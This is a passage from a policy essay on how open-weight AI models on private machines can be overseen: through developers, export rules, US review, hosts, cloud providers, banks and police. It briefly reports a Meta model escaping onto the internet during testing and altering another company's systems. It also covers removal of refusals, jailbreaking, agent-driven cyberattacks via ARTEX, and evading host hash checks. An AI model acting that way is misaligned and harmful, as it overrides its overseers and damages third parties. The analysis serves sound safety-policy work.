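A ban after the first attack also couldn't remove the models people had already downloaded. Those models would be about as dangerous as the one used in the attack, which limits the damage somewhat, at least at first. Alexander's willingness to wait seems reasonable for hacking, where attacks are frequent and victims can usually recover, but it seems like a gamble for biology.

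### What does oversight take from the owner?

The answer depends on whether the overseer looks at the owner's thoughts and prompts, the model's abilities, its actions towards other people, or the harm it has done. For example, a novelist might use a model on her laptop to write scenes about a poisoner, while a landlord might have an agent on his own computer that reads rental applications, rejects most of them and emails the applicants.

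Oversight of prompts intrudes most on the user. To watch what the novelist asks, someone would need a program on her laptop that she couldn't switch off, and it would read her drafts along with anything else she typed. Most of its alarms would also be false. Suppose that 10 in every million users are planning a murder, and that the program flags 99% of them and 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag about 10 would-be murderers and 10,000 innocent people. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real, and the novelist would very likely be among the people falsely flagged.

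Tests of a model's abilities intrude on users much less, because they happen before release and nobody has to enter the novelist's home or read her prompts. She still loses something if the results persuade a developer to withhold a model, or to filter its training data so broadly that it can't write about violence. Tests would be far more intrusive if they applied to every version that an owner fine-tunes, because a model trained on the novelist's drafts may reveal parts of them. A threshold that exempts less capable models, as Amodei suggests, would spare most owners that intrusion.

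Oversight of actions doesn't restrict the novelist while she works alone, but it does affect the landlord, because he is making decisions about other people. An authority could send him pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's surname and compare the replies, without needing his weights or prompts. He would lose the chance to discriminate unnoticed, but owning the computer never gave him a right to do so.

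This kind of oversight can expand, however. If the applicants with foreign surnames kept getting rejected, the authority would want to see the agent's instructions, and would then be reading the landlord's prompts after all. That seems fair if the authority must have good evidence first and looks only at the instructions about tenants. It would be much less fair if every landlord had to hand over everything in advance.

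Holding owners responsible after harm occurs interferes least with careful owners, and Hartford already accepts it in the last premise. The landlord may have to keep records so that a rejected applicant can challenge a decision, which is a small burden for someone running a business. The novelist has no such reason to log her use of the model, and requiring her to do so would have most of the same problems as monitoring her prompts.

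Neither example covers the most difficult kind of owner, someone who works alone at home on something that could kill strangers. Until he acts, his conversations about poisons or viruses may look just like the novelist's. Oversight of his actions may come too late, and a lawsuit certainly will. Unless we accept that risk, we can either monitor everyone's prompts or try to keep the most dangerous abilities out of models anyone can download.

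Hartford would object that wanting to know how to build a bomb is completely different from building one. He is right about nearly everyone who asks, which is a good reason not to read people's prompts but a much weaker reason for every model to be able to answer. An owner who cares most about privacy might therefore want strict tests before release, because the fewer dangerous abilities a downloaded model has, the less excuse anyone has to watch the person using it.

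## What oversight still reaches a model on someone's own machine?

A fraudster could download an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, fine-tune it at home on old scam emails and use it to write to strangers. An accountant could run the original model on her office computer so that her clients' tax records never leave the building. Good oversight would hinder the fraudster without making the accountant's work much harder. The developer, the government, the site that hosts the file, the companies that rent out processors and the victim's bank all have some chance to act, but at different times and with different information.

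### Developers that hold back weights

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it has to decide before release whether to withhold them. DeepSeek, which became popular by letting people download its models, published a policy on 3 December 2026 that sets conditions for future releases. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek will rate each model separately for each risk, since a model that is weaker than its rivals overall may still be unusually good at hacking.

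Inc. Russia describes three levels, which depend on how the model compares with others.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open models | The planned checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open models, but below the best closed ones | A further assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee, perhaps with a release in stages |
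| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models | Confirmation of a sufficient safety margin |

If DeepSeek can't confirm that margin, it may delay the release, publish a different version or limit particular abilities. It may still offer the model through its website, because it judges online access separately.

DeepSeek also plans to test models intended for download with its online service's filters switched off. This is closer to what an owner will run, though an owner can also train away the model's refusals, as OpenAI's researchers did when they tested gpt-oss. The plan is a clear improvement on DeepSeek's earlier practice. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety tests in the documentation for V3.2, released in December 2025. Other Chinese developers have also published few safety results. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a Bulgarian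 news report, cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Only 3.6% of them, about 31, came with published safety results.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how strict the new policy is, because DeepSeek only has to document the safety margin internally and bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement. The levels also shift as other companies' models improve. If a DeepSeek model matched the best closed models at planning a certain kind of attack, and no other models could plan it, the DeepSeek model would be at L3. If the closed models improved over the next year, the same model would drop to L2, although it would be just as dangerous.

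Comparing a model with other open models makes more sense than comparing it with closed ones. Withholding an ability that anyone can already download achieves little, but if people can get an ability only from a closed model, that model's developer can still watch how they use it.

DeepSeek hasn't announced that it will withhold any particular model, but Ding and Anderson reported in Business Standard in November 2026 that Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Z.AI ran security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3.

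None of this would stop the fraudster, who already has his model and doesn't need the abilities of a leading closed model to write a convincing email. The accountant loses nothing today, but a company that wants the most capable model for confidential work may have to send its data to the developer or settle for a weaker model. Z.AI's warnings look like the best trade-off among these measures, because once an organisation repairs a flaw, no private copy of the model can exploit it there, and lawful owners lose at most a little time.

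### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed restricting or banning exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reports that the bans would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, as well as agents built for settings such as national defence. Ding and Anderson report that the bans would also cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

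For other advanced models, a company would need a licence to export the weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need one if it met any of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

By 20 October, no released Chinese model had met the first condition. The largest training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models, including Kimi K3, had met the second condition.

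The proposal is less strict on open weights than these conditions suggest. Weights that are already public would be exempt, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that China's commerce ministry also promises automatic licences for open-source development. Developers with such a licence would only have to register first, though registration could still matter because it would give the ministry advance notice of a release. Running a covered model on servers abroad would also count as an export, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), so the rules could affect people who rent access to models as well as those who download them.

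The size threshold applies to models that hardly anyone runs at home. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 1 TB, 57 times as much as the fraudster's model. A small model could still need a licence if it led the world in some speciality, because the top-ten condition is so broad. The licence requirement might deprive lawful owners of a useful new model, but it wouldn't affect a version that the fraudster made at home from weights that were already public.

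### What the United States reviews

President Trump asked developers, in an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause that bars using the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

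The testing framework that followed in August apparently covers only closed models and does not restrict open models after their release, according to people briefed on it who spoke to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Officials told companies that the framework might include open-weight models later, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). The White House did not publish the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so these accounts depend on what officials and unnamed sources told reporters.

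MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, illustrates why the exemption is odd. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. If the accounts of the framework are right, the government could ask to review version 1.1, which Meta can still correct or withdraw, but not version 1.2, which Meta couldn't recall once the weights were published.

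Congress could make reviews compulsory. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan discussion draft that would set federal AI rules and temporarily override some state laws. Lawmakers circulate a discussion draft for comment, and it has no legal force. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that a congressional report in November recommended tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for American open-weight models. Those measures would affect companies and future models more than the copies people already have.

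Meta, Google and OpenAI, which have all released open-weight models, are among the companies that have also made commitments under an AI accord with the Trump administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor at Meta might catch a fault before the company publishes a model, which would help every later owner, but the auditor won't see what a fraudster does with the model afterwards.

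### Two proposals for open-weight models

MacCarthy wants the government to test open-weight models as it tests closed ones, and to ban those that fail. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* instead proposes giving American AI companies the protection from competition law that they want in order to cooperate on security. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

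Both proposals give outsiders a larger role than DeepSeek's policy does, since DeepSeek assesses its own models. MacCarthy worries mainly that dangerous models will reach the market, while the Manhattan Institute worries that there will be too few good American models on it. A government could adopt both proposals, but it would have to decide how much danger is acceptable, because a strict test would leave few capable models to publish and a lenient one would let through dangerous models that nobody can recall.

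The tests also need to cover what owners do after release. The 2026 framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI treats accidental damage from fine-tuning as a separate risk from deliberate removal of safeguards. A model might do well on tests for one and badly on tests for the other. An accountant who trains a model on her own letters needs to know about accidental damage, while her neighbours have more reason to worry about deliberate removal.

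### Would restrictions push owners towards worse models?

People who want an open-weight model may respond to restrictions by choosing a different one. The Manhattan Institute argues that this already happens, because American companies release open-weight models too irregularly to plan around. Many developers use Chinese models instead, which independent tests found much easier to jailbreak (to get past their safeguards with prompts) or hijack.

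Price makes the switch more tempting. Uren cites the congressional report's finding that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers buy access online. According to the report, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding program Cursor, said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. They did not list safety, although DoorDash checks model files with hashes and treats the model's output as untrusted.

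An outright ban could make this worse. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who says a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the weights. MacCarthy replies that governments also ban guns and child sexual abuse material, even though some people still obtain them, and that forcing a dangerous model underground would keep most ordinary users and companies away from it. He also wants to require safety tests before any model, Chinese or American, can be sold in the United States.

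A ban on a model would probably stop companies from using it, but not determined criminals. Copyright law has had a similar effect on films. It hasn't ended piracy, but few cinemas show pirated films. Pirated films are a closer comparison than guns because one downloaded file can become a million copies.

The argument that restrictions push people to worse models is stronger against broad restrictions than narrow ones. If the accountant's preferred model disappeared, she might choose one that instructions hidden in an email could hijack more easily, which would make her clients less safe. But she would have no reason to switch if a developer only removed the model's knowledge of biological weapons. The argument also depends on another supplier being willing to provide a replacement. DeepSeek and Alibaba are less willing than they were, but other suppliers remain, and the argument requires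 only one.

### Hosts and copies

After release, a host such as Hugging Face can label a model, require people to request access to it, or remove it. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned on posts from an abusive internet forum. But hosts don't remove every model that has been altered to stop refusing requests, and Hugging Face lists thousands of them.

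Removing a file from one site doesn't affect the copies elsewhere. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Its publisher eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate widely. Something similar happened with ARTEX, a program that connects language models to hacking tools. Its author withdrew the code in October 2026 because of misuse, but iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that copies still circulate, including a commercial edition.

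A host can use hashes to block exact copies of a file it has removed, but an uploader can get past this check by changing a single weight. Comparing the weights would catch more copies, but only on sites that choose to do it.

Small models are also easy to pass around without a public site. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, the fraudster's 17.5 GB model takes

17.5 billion × 8 ÷ 100 million = 1,400 seconds,

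or about 23 minutes, to send to a friend. Kimi K3, at 1.4 TB, takes 31 hours. Removal from the main hosts would therefore be a bigger nuisance for people who want the largest models.

No host will see the fraudster's fine-tuned version unless he uploads it. The accountant could keep using her model after a host removed it, but she might miss a later correction. Requiring everyone to show identification before downloading would burden lawful users more than removal does, because a list of who has which model would be sensitive.

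### Rented processors and export controls

When someone rents processors, the cloud company has records of which account paid, how many processors it used and for how long. If the company also manages the model, it may be able to read the requests. MacCarthy points out that an American ban could reach cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Hugging Face. That would affect anyone who rents a dozen data-centre processors to run Kimi K3.

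A home computer creates no such record. The hobbyist's hour of fine-tuning in the kidney patient's case would look to his electricity company much like an hour of video games. Even measuring private use is hard. In August 2026, open-weight models received 60% of the tokens that Americans sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Uren writes that these figures leave out everything people run on their own machines, and the congressional report says they could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models.

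Export controls apply mainly when a company sells chips across a border. The United States and its allies keep the most advanced AI chips from China, and ChinaTalk describes Chinese developers as short of computing power. This may slow the training of large models and so delay the small models trained on their outputs, but it doesn't affect graphics cards that people already have at home.

Cloud checks wouldn't affect the accountant unless her own computer couldn't handle the work. Then she would have to identify herself to a provider and trust it with her clients' records. A rule requiring providers to read customers' requests would remove much of the reason for choosing an open-weight model.

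### Closing an account, or finding a private copy

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and close accounts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. The attackers had already succeeded in a few cases, but over ten days Anthropic closed the accounts it identified, worked with the authorities and notified affected organisations, which might not have noticed anything wrong.

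A year later, a group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX to attack more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the agents ran mostly on a DeepSeek model and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers broke into nine of the organisations, and recovered transcripts in which a human operator gave the agents instructions in Chinese.

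It is unclear whether Vapor Panda ran the DeepSeek model on its own machines or paid for access. If it used DeepSeek's service, the company could have seen the requests and closed the account, but nobody could have done either if Vapor Panda ran its own copy.

The scale of the attack gives a weak clue. In one intrusion, the planning agents went through about 1.4 billion tokens of input. A computer that read 2,000 tokens a second would need

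1.4 billion ÷ 2,000 = 700,000 seconds,

or about eight days. That would be slow for a campaign against more than 200 targets in 11 days, which suggests rented or data-centre hardware. However, software can often reuse its work on text it has already read, so the real amount of computing may have been much smaller.

Closing accounts is also less effective when attackers can easily switch models. According to iTnews, ARTEX can use models from Anthropic, OpenAI, or any service with an OpenAI-compatible API. Many programs for running models at home also provide one. An attacker whose account is closed can therefore continue with a model on their own machine, though it may be less capable.

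Investigators can still find clues about who is running a model when they have no account to examine. Help Net Security describes a separate campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, in which the model ran on the attackers' own server. Kaspersky, the security company that studied the campaign, found Chinese comments in the attackers' scripts and saw that the attackers mostly restarted the server during business hours. These clues suggested a Chinese-speaking operator, but Kaspersky couldn't link the attack to a known group.

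A fraudster who runs a model on their own machine has no account for anyone to close. An accountant who runs one the same way benefits from the same privacy, and it would be hard to remove that privacy for the fraudster without also removing it for the accountant.

### Banks, platforms, suppliers and police

The fraudster has to get a victim to pay him, and a bank can see an unusual payment to a new account without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the email. British banks have a strong reason to look because, since October 2024, they have normally had to refund customers who are tricked into sending money within the UK, up to £85,000. The receiving bank usually has to cover half, so it also has a reason to notice accounts that fraudsters open. The accountant may occasionally have to wait for a genuine payment to clear, but these checks don't involve reading her prompts.

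Online platforms can act in a similar way. Email services can block a sender who suddenly writes to thousands of strangers. America's Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including fakes made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. The rule applies whether the image came from a closed service or a model on a laptop.

Some dangerous projects also need materials. In the EU, businesses have 24 hours to report suspicious purchases of certain chemicals used in explosives. Many companies that make DNA to order check requests against the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and bacteria. Someone with an unrestricted model still has to get past these checks, unless they can find a supplier that skips them or use materials that nobody monitors. The checks also apply to people who learned what they needed from a textbook.

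Police can act after a crime, and sometimes while someone is preparing one. With a warrant, they can seize the fraudster's computer, where the fine-tuned model and its collection of scam emails would be useful evidence. The executive order of June 2026 also directs the US Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Prosecutors still have to find the person, which is especially difficult if he lives abroad.

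All of these checks can be too slow. iTnews reports that another group using ARTEX sometimes went from choosing a target to privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. A bank can delay a payment overnight, but an organisation under attack may not have time for a person to review anything. It has to fix weaknesses beforehand and let software block suspicious activity.

These checks reach a small model fine-tuned at home better than any rule about releases. They cost lawful owners little, although banks, suppliers and their customers pay for them. But they work only when the model's user needs something from someone else. If a man's own model encourages him to hurt himself, no bank or supplier is involved, and a friend may be the only person with a chance to notice.
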